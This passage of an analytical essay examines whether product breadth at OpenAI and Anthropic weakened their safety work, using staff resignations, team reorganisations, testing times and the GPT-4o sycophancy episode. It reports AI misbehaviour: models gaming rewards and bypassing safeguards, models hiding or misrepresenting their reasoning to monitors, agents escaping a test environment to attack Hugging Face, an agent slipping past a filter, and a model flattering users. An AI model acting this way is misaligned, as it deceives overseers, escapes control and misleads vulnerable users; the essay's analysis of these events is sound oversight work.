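Hitzig expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's principles, but worried that an advertising business would later create "strong incentives to override its own rules". She supported this forecast with the example of Facebook, which broke promises about users' control over their data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended advertising as a way to offer AI to people who can't afford a subscription. He was responding to a Super Bowl commercial in which Anthropic mocked chatbot adverts, not to Hitzig.

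Her objection is to the incentives advertising creates, and it would apply equally to a company whose only product was a chatbot with adverts. One of her proposed remedies even depends on having several sources of income. She suggested OpenAI could use profits from one service or group of customers to cover the cost of another. This is similar to the economic case for breadth, in which profitable ventures pay for safety research.

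Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in the same week. He had led its Safeguards Research Team and worked on defences against bioterrorism. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions under constant pressure. He didn't say where the pressure came from or name a decision it had changed. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". The pressure could have come from customers, rivals or investors, so the letter is hard to use as evidence for any one cause. But Sharma described this pressure at a company with far fewer kinds of business than OpenAI.

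### Competition

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build an AI that could improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026).

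Coxon gave a different reason for each company. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He did not mention products or side businesses in either explanation. His account of Anthropic is close to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, described earlier, in which a team cuts corners because it dislikes the idea of a rival winning. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on.

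In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His statement was therefore much narrower than the headlines suggested. He reported that his colleagues believed they were in a race, and he predicted how that would affect safety work. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work at the two companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but never fake.

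Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems too complex for people to check directly, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026).

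Hubinger's explanation differs from Coxon's. If alignment is very hard, Anthropic could do as much safety work as anyone could ask and still not solve it. Closing a product might free some researchers, but that wouldn't guarantee a solution. Neither company immediately answered Huamani's request for comment on Coxon's posts. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

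### Models that staff think unsafe to release

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported on concerns that went well beyond a few public resignations. It had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary by the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

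The sources described two technical problems. The first arises from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward without doing the task properly, and may bypass safeguards if that raises their score. The second is that some of the most advanced internal models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy their monitors. Developers check models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work.

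Both problems come from how developers train models and how capable the models have become, so a developer with no side businesses would have them too. But some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which is closer to the concern about shipping pressure. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Axios did not name these employees and gave no reply from executives to that particular charge. The fear was about future choices, and none of the summaries describes a release that went ahead over staff objections.

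OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. That delay is more informative than either company's promises, because Anthropic gave up time in a close race. Judging how much it gave up would require knowing the delay's length and cost.

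More than two dozen sources are much stronger evidence than one, but they don't show what proportion of staff share these worries. The two companies employ thousands of people, and worried staff had more reason to talk to a reporter. Researchers inside the companies also see unusually powerful systems. Parekh estimates that one 36-hour Anthropic research run used about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text developers use to measure a model's output) as a customer could get in that time by using a $200-a-month plan to its limit. Staff therefore learn early what models can do, but they may overestimate how soon those abilities will affect everyone else.

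### How many statements blame breadth

None of these ten statements or groups of statements clearly blames breadth itself.

| Speaker and date | Main causes named | Nearest reference to breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Priority given to products; lack of compute | "Shiny products" |
| Kokotajlo, August 2024 | Distrust of leaders; incentives of the race to AGI | None |
| Brundage, October 2024 | Limits on publishing; wish for independence | None |
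| Hitzig, February 2026 | Incentives from advertising | One venture |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Unspecified pressures | None |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Competition; danger of the models | None |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Danger of the models | None |
| Marks, September 2026 | Competition and commercial pressure; danger of the models | None |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | OpenAI's near-term interests; reaction to safety concerns | None |
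| Unnamed staff, November 2026 | Danger of the models; fear that profits will come first | None |

Spreading across many ventures could still weaken safety work, even though none of the ten statements blames it. Leike knew that his team was short of processors, but an extra venture may cause a shortage without the safety team knowing which venture used the chips. Someone who thinks AI may soon kill everyone is also unlikely to write about a video app in a resignation letter. The managers who divide compute between teams would know more about whether new ventures take it from safety work, but none of the ten statements comes from them.

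Sharma, Coxon and Marks all described pressure at Anthropic, which had stayed mostly with text and code. Staff can evidently feel that pressure even at a developer without a wide range of businesses, although more businesses could still add to it.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in public are not a random sample of staff. Those who think the safety work is going well have no reason to resign over it, and newspapers would rarely report that they stayed. Resignations can therefore show that one team had a problem, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem was. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, also went on to work on safety at Anthropic, a direct competitor, and Sutskever started another competitor. They may have sincerely believed that OpenAI was the wrong place for safety research, but their new companies also stood to gain if customers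 and researchers agreed.

Current staff have reasons to say too little, since public criticism could harm their careers and reduce the value of the shares many of them hold. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company later. OpenAI dropped these terms after they became public, but complaints from before then probably understate what former staff thought.

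After a recruiting contest in 2025, some of the most sought-after researchers had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, favourable terms for receiving their shares and considerable freedom to speak publicly, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Companies can't easily replace these researchers, so they may be able to criticise an employer safely when a junior engineer can't. Public statements may therefore come disproportionately from people with secure positions, who are not necessarily the ones who lose compute or staff when a company expands.

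Critics suspect the opposite bias, arguing that talk of human extinction makes AI products seem more powerful than they are, which raises valuations and invites regulation that favours the largest companies. That motive fits Coxon poorly, since he left Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares. But he still held equity in OpenAI, so he had some stake in the industry's valuation.

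Other critics think the fears are sincere but exaggerated. According to Goldman, the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought in 2024 that concern about AI's threat to humanity was overhyped and that AGI was still decades away. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalled hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That prediction was wrong, which is a good reason to be careful with insiders' forecasts but less reason to doubt what they report about their own work. Leike's team could have been short of compute however far away AGI was, though the shortage would matter less if the team had decades to catch up.

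The most credible remarks are those that went against the speaker's interest or argument. Hubinger said publicly that the company he worked for had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon admitted that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, although an example would have strengthened his case. Brundage recommended working at the company he was leaving. Together, these remarks point more to a shortage of solutions and a fear of what competition will do than to safety teams that had already lost out to other products.

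## OpenAI before and after it cut its side projects

OpenAI launched products quickly in 2025 and began closing some of them in 2026. If its range of ventures had been the main obstacle to its safety work, that work should have gained people, compute or authority once the cuts began. Comparing the periods before and after the cuts doesn't rely on what departing staff believed had caused their troubles. The comparison is limited, though, because it covers only one company over two years, and much else at OpenAI changed during that time.

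### The expansion of 2025

During 2025 OpenAI announced the Sora video app, the Atlas web browser, shopping features for ChatGPT and a hardware device developed with Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer. Altman likened the approach to "betting on a series of startups" within the company, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Unlike the separate startups an investor might back, OpenAI's ventures took processors, engineers and managers' time from one another.

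Current and former employees told the Journal that OpenAI had lost focus because it ran so many projects in parallel, and that compute often moved between teams at short notice. Some of the products did not justify the effort. The Sora app topped Apple's App Store after launching in September 2025, but its usage then levelled off. An agent that could operate a web browser reportedly lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for. Six current and former employees described similar distractions to the New York Times, in an article carried by DT Next. Some staff had a private chat, jokingly called "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", where they discussed how to build products that Altman had just announced on social media.

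Suddenly reallocating compute probably harms research more than products. A product team that loses processors for two weeks launches a little late, while a researcher halfway through a three-month experiment may have to abandon it. The employees in these two reports described a company where a safety team could easily have lost processors to Sora or Atlas, but none of them said that this had happened.

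Long-term research also had to compete with ChatGPT for resources. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that some senior staff had left over the change. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that long-term research still used most of the company's compute. If the Financial Times was right, concentrating on one product hurt exploratory research, as March's theory of exploration and exploitation would predict. Side projects don't explain that loss well, because Altman was postponing some of them at the time.

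### The refocus of March 2026

According to Mint, OpenAI's executives had recognised by the time of Simo's speech against side quests that a "do everything all at once" strategy had put them on the defensive. She called Anthropic's success with business customers a "wake-up call". Competition was therefore the immediate reason for the cuts, and the reports of her speech don't mention safety work as a reason.

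Altman, Simo and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reviewed OpenAI's projects to decide which were working. Later in March, Altman told staff that the company would wind down the Sora app, which employees had complained was a drag on its computing resources, The Information reported. The closure freed processors but cost OpenAI a planned $1 billion investment from Disney that was linked to Sora.

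On the same day, Altman also announced that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and building data centres.

The cuts did not lead Altman to supervise safety work more closely, though his withdrawal may not have weakened the teams. He had also left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, and *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) describes that step as part of a reform that made the committee independent and gave it more power.

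Simo went on medical leave in early April, and other executives divided her duties, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). In July she gave up her full-time job, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took charge of its products. Simo, who had argued for the refocus, was therefore absent for most of its first months.

### Where the people and processors went

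Brockman explained the new priorities in an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The top two were a personal assistant and a system that can solve hard problems for people. He said OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those two. Sora's video models work very differently from the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and he thought it would be very hard to keep developing both kinds with limited compute. OpenAI kept image generation because it uses the GPT design. He said deciding how to divide compute was becoming more painful.

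Based on Brockman's account, closing a venture would be unlikely to free processors for safety teams. OpenAI's main products already needed more compute than the company had, so they could use everything freed by closing the Sora app. Brockman did not name safety among the recipients, but this is weak evidence because Kantrowitz was asking about products and research bets.

DT Next lists three destinations for OpenAI's resources: the coding tool Codex, a desktop "super app" and advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI shifted some compute towards safety in 2026, but none of these accounts of the refocus links that shift to the projects it closed. This suggests that competition for customers was a bigger obstacle to safety work than the video app.

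It is harder to trace where the projects' staff went. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, and Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI for Science, left in April, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026). Brockman said Sora research would continue for use in robotics.

However, Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that OpenAI also broke up its robotics team in November 2026, moving robotics research under Chen and hardware under Brockman. OpenAI had expected progress in robotics to build on Sora, but later concluded that its general models could do the work without a separate organisation. None of these reports describes staff from Sora or robotics moving to safety. Specialists in video models might be of limited use in safety work anyway, though the same processors can be used for both.

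In the multitask model, cuts like these could fail to increase safety effort. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, closes seven of its ten ventures while the interference between tasks, *k*, stays at 0.5. If every task carries a reward of 1, safety effort rises from 0.17 to 0.40. But Larch is making the cuts because a rival is taking its customers, so its managers also raise the reward for each remaining venture to *a*. Safety effort is then 1.6 − 1.2*a*. If they raise the reward by 20%, to 1.2, safety effort is 0.16, slightly less than before the cuts.

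### Safety teams closed, merged and moved

OpenAI began reorganising its safety work well before it widened its range of products. When the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned in May 2024, the company moved their researchers into its research division. When Brundage left that October, it closed the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. Fortune reported that the new chief economist took over part of the work, but that Brundage did not say where the other staff were going.

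In February 2026 OpenAI closed a third team, Mission Alignment. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned in July. The team worked more on explaining OpenAI's mission than on technical research, although Gizmodo suggests it was Superalignment's successor. Mission Alignment's closure is therefore weaker evidence of a decline in alignment research than Superalignment's.

The largest change came in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen, the chief research officer, placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left the company. His department had covered alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head.

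| Date | Team or body | What changed | OpenAI's range of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Closed; researchers joined the research division | Before the expansion |
| September 2024 | Safety and Security Committee | Became independent; Altman left | Before the expansion |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Closed; staff moved to other teams | Before the expansion |
| April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Appeared in the revised Preparedness Framework as an internal committee of staff | Expanding |
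| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Closed; leader became chief futurist | Broad, a month before the refocus |
| March 2026 | Safety and security teams | Altman gave up direct oversight | Cuts beginning |
| July 2026 | Safety systems | Merged with research under Glaese | After the first cuts |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness | Senior staff in existing teams took over separate risks; OpenAI denies closing the team | After the first cuts |

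OpenAI closed none of these teams in 2025, when it announced most of its new products. This is some evidence against the claim that breadth was the main threat to them. But the table covers only changes that became public, and a team can lose half its processors and still stay open. A closure may also do less harm than it appears to if the researchers continue the same work under another manager.

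Departures are a second, equally imperfect measure. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, OpenAI lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams, in the summer of 2026. Other parts of the company also lost senior people that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer alongside them, and quotes a source who thought the executive departures were an overdue removal of weak leaders. Altman had given another explanation for earlier safety departures in a New Yorker profile, saying "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. If he was right, researchers might have left even if OpenAI had only one product.

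### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to judge whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its duties to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this in a statement that Constantin (2026) added to *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article based on the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, and research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, according to the spokesperson.

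ETV Bharat received the same denial, which it reported in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated hers. She acknowledged she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two accounts agree on much of what happened, including that different people are responsible for different dangers. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ on whether specialists spread across the company still count as a team. Neither gives the number of people working on preparedness before and after July, which would be more informative than the team's name.

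Splitting the work has some advantages. A biologist who sits with the engineers building filters against bioweapons requests can correct their mistakes early. But dangers can combine. A model that is only fairly good at hacking may be more worrying if it is also good at improving AI systems, and two specialists might each judge their own part of the risk acceptable. Constantin argued in her original article, written before OpenAI replied, that no single team now had a view of all the risks. Jain could combine the specialists' assessments herself, since they all report to her, but she also has to run the rest of safety systems.

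OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Someone has to decide that a model has reached that level, and the decision may be very expensive. A group whose only job is to assess catastrophic risk has less reason to avoid that conclusion than a manager who is also responsible for the model's progress.

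According to Constantin, OpenAI described the new arrangement as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. A company cutting whatever it considers peripheral could easily treat a small specialist team as peripheral too. If that happened here, narrowing OpenAI's focus weakened a safety team instead of protecting it. This is unproven, given OpenAI's denial.

### The case for safety inside research

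OpenAI argues that safety work is more effective when it is part of research. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes a statement in which Chen said safety needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". The argument is serious because a model can learn to cheat on its tests during training, and staff who see it only when it is finished can report the fault but may have no time to correct it. Researchers who work beside the people training the model can change the rewards, and may also find it easier to get compute.

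Safety staff at OpenAI had some access to the people who design its models. In the summer of 2026, Balesni sent colleagues, including the chief scientist, a proposal that companies avoid model designs whose reasoning people can't read. He also discussed a similar proposal of his own with a board member and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three dismissed researchers, recall in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff could disagree openly until the week the three lost their jobs. That access may owe more to OpenAI's old habits than to the July merger.

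In a memo to staff, Chen gave a less reassuring reason for the change. He wrote that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, so coordinating safety work was harder than ever. Merging the teams may help them keep up, but it does not slow the schedule. A safety team that fits into a short release cycle may do less testing than one that can insist on a longer cycle.

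A manager who runs both research and safety also has conflicting duties. When METR was preparing to investigate OpenAI's agents, Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. If research and safety had had separate heads, each of these reasonable concerns could have had a senior advocate, and someone above them would have had to choose. Because Glaese ran both, she may have had to settle the question herself.

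Critics raised a similar objection in 2024, when OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers. Holmes, writing in The Information, thought their scepticism was justified, partly because the new structure seemed to concentrate power under Altman. NASA's experience before the Columbia disaster supports the critics, since its safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. But the US Navy's safety organisations work closely with engineers and still have the authority to refuse a request.

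OpenAI could also combine the two arrangements, with alignment researchers inside the research division and a separate group that can stop a launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee provides part of this structure, but it depends on others for most of its information. Placing safety work inside research probably improves the design of models, though the evidence for this is mostly OpenAI's own reasoning, and safety work placed there does not replace an independent check.

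### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. The New York Times saw the messages and published an article, which The Straits Times also ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI told The New York Times that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

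This is the clearest evidence of shipping pressure at OpenAI, because it consists of a specific warning and a specific reply about a release date. Executives did not say that a video app or a browser had left no security staff available. Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed incidents similar to the agents' escape, according to The Straits Times, although OpenAI's models were involved in the largest known number. Anthropic has far fewer kinds of product than Google or Meta, so such a failure doesn't require a wide range of businesses.

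The July merger is unlikely to have caused the breach. News of the merger appeared on 10 July and, according to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, so the new structure had hardly begun to operate. The reorganisation could still have slowed the response. Wired reported, according to Axios, that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" when the company learned of the escapes.

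OpenAI then slowed down. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September an agent in another training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would also pause training, evaluation and any tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

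These pauses put OpenAI at a disadvantage in a close race, and they are the best evidence that it became more cautious after it narrowed its focus. In a Fortune interview, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports a complaint from David Robinson, a former employee who helped write the Preparedness Framework, that OpenAI still "sprints from one launch to the next". It also includes a spokesperson's response that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

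The timing makes it hard to credit the refocus for this caution. OpenAI had begun cutting projects in March, but it announced the August pause only after its agents had attacked another company, and it widened the September pause after a further incident. Employees were also pressing for restraint, and Korbak and colleagues write that 394 of them signed a petition for "pacing" frontier development. A public failure and pressure from employees would explain the pauses even if OpenAI had kept the Sora app.

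### What narrowing can and cannot explain

OpenAI's safety problems began before its 2025 expansion and continued after the first cuts, so they probably had another main cause, or several. Superalignment's complaint about compute, the loss of AGI safety specialists and the closure of AGI Readiness all came before the expansion. If breadth had been the main cause, safety should have improved somewhat in the months after March 2026, before the breach forced an improvement. OpenAI is not reported to have moved staff or compute from the closed projects to safety in those months.

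This comparison doesn't rule out the weaker claim that breadth was one burden among many. OpenAI's safety work might have been in a worse state by July if the Sora app had still been using scarce processors, though nobody can observe that alternative. The comparison is also biased against finding a benefit from cutting products, because several other pressures on safety work grew while the number of products fell.

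Stronger models were one source of the added work. Korbak and colleagues mention an investigation into why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to check by reading their written reasoning. Chen's memo adds that OpenAI was training models more often, which also increased the work. Closing a video app would do little about either problem.

OpenAI was also preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and it changed many of its senior managers in the summer of 2026, ETV Bharat reports. Its annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, but Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. Axios describes Brockman's new leadership team as an attempt to overtake Anthropic among business customers. The listing and the competition with Anthropic give OpenAI's executives strong reasons to hurry their next model, even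 with fewer side projects to manage.

OpenAI's cuts were also partial. It kept building advertising, devices and new business tools, so the comparison is between a very broad company and a fairly broad one. Much deeper cuts might have had a different effect, particularly if OpenAI had committed in advance to using the freed compute for safety.

There were also only about four months between Simo's speech and the breach, and the two employees had sent their warnings months before the breach, perhaps before the cuts had taken effect. Hiring an experienced alignment researcher can take four months, and training a new one takes years. Closing an app in March 2026 could not have allowed OpenAI to replace the specialists it lost in 2024 by that July.

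A longer comparison would have a different problem. Comparing OpenAI in autumn 2026 with OpenAI a year earlier will show fewer side projects and more pauses in training, but the attack on Hugging Face happened between those dates. It will be hard to tell whether any later gain in safety work came from the company's narrower focus or from its response to the attack.

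## Testing and disclosure when models are released

In 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models, and they received a reply about a release date. One exchange can't show how often developers put deadlines ahead of such warnings. Release records cover more cases, because developers release models publicly and usually publish some account of the tests. In some cases, staff and outside testers have also described how much time they had for testing.

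### From finished model to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks new models for ChatGPT. With the safeguards and approvals that other developers also use, the process has roughly these steps:

- Capability tests: staff give the model fixed sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and score its answers.
- Hands-on testing: experienced staff spend time talking to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should. OpenAI informally calls these "vibe checks".
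- Safety tests: staff check that the model won't help malicious users and that it responds well to questions about suicide or health. They test the most capable models for their potential to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- Red teaming: staff and outside specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI does this for frontier models and for new kinds of product that carry extra risk.
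- Safeguards: engineers add filters and monitoring to deal with the dangers that the tests revealed.
- A/B test: a small number of customers use the new model, and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other customers.
- System card and sign-off: the developer writes up its safety tests, and managers decide whether to launch.

These steps overlap, and a bad result can send a model back for more training. Not every test can stop a launch. In early 2025, OpenAI could block a release based on its tests for misuse, but it used its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress.

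Safety sign-off depends on a few people. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are adequate. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for two months and made "all of the evaluation calls" about which precautions were necessary. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. If staff couldn't tell, outsiders have little chance of checking whether anyone skipped a step to meet a deadline.

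### Testing times at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days. Its sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The word "reckless" came from someone testing a model at the time.

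Both City AM and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) link the shorter tests to a race between developers. Neither mentions OpenAI's other products. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety practices and pointed to its newly updated Preparedness Framework, but a written policy can't show how many days testers had for a particular model.

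The eight sources knew their own deadlines, so their accounts are good evidence that some testers had very little time, but weaker evidence that testing as a whole had become worse. GPT-4 is also a demanding comparison, because OpenAI had to devise many tests for it that staff could reuse on later models, and a modest update may need less work than an entirely new model. But later models can do more harm, which is a reason to test them for longer.

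A short test can still be thorough if software checks most of the answers. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, wants to check its chat assistant's answers to 50,000 dangerous requests. One person spending two minutes on each answer would need about 42 working weeks. A program that checked 500 at a time, taking 30 seconds per batch, would get through the same 50,000 in 50 minutes.

Automation helps much less with problems that nobody has thought of, because it repeats tests that staff have already written. A good red teamer can notice something odd and spend days investigating it. Outside specialists also need time to learn how a model behaves. Some questions, such as whether a model helps beginners carry out laboratory work, require experiments with volunteers, and more computing power won't speed up the volunteers' work.

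Developers also need time to act on what they find. If Larch's automated test reveals a serious fault the day before launch, engineers must retrain the model and repeat the tests, or managers must accept the fault. A fixed launch date could therefore weaken safety work even if every planned test took place. The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of this risk without the number of days left for repairs.

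### GPT-4o's excessive flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The company later explained why it had launched the faulty model. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering people, the updated model could confirm their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who were mentally unwell or emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

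The fault probably came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The update did well in capability and behaviour tests, and customers in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not turned that work into a test for new models.

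The update measured well, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

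In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before other customers. OpenAI had not announced the sycophantic update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to explain the known limitations of minor updates in future.

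More time would not necessarily have prevented OpenAI's mistake, because a longer A/B test would have confirmed that people liked being flattered. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest error was to follow automated tests and A/B tests over the judgment of the people who had used the model. OpenAI had measured users' approval but had only its experts' impressions to weigh against it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory describes a similar problem, in which work with a measurable result displaces work without one.

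OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline in its account, or testers who were busy with other products. It might have left out commercial pressure, since a company has reason to explain its own mistakes flatteringly, but the explanation it gave is embarrassing enough to be credible. The unfinished research on emotional reliance is the detail that best fits a shortage of staff. It could equally mean that managers thought the problem was unimportant, and OpenAI says personal advice had not been a primary focus.

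### Late and missing system cards

System cards let outsiders compare what a developer tested with what it released. In 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House they would publish safety reports for major new models. Google and xAI also agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose models' capabilities and risk assessments. Several later releases came without a system card.

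| Model | Release | First system card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025, as a preview | 16 April 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned; OpenAI said it was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | Dated 14 July 2026 |

When Google launched the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it described the model as its most capable. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that on 2 April Google said the model had been tested before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Two weeks later Google published a six-page model card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the information about safety tests "meager", Fortune reported. Google said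 it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its promises.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a release. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report after making the 2.5 series generally available. Its critics thought the obligation began when the public could use the model. If a developer can postpone a full report by calling a model a preview, it can meet a commercial deadline without the report and still satisfy its own definition of transparency.

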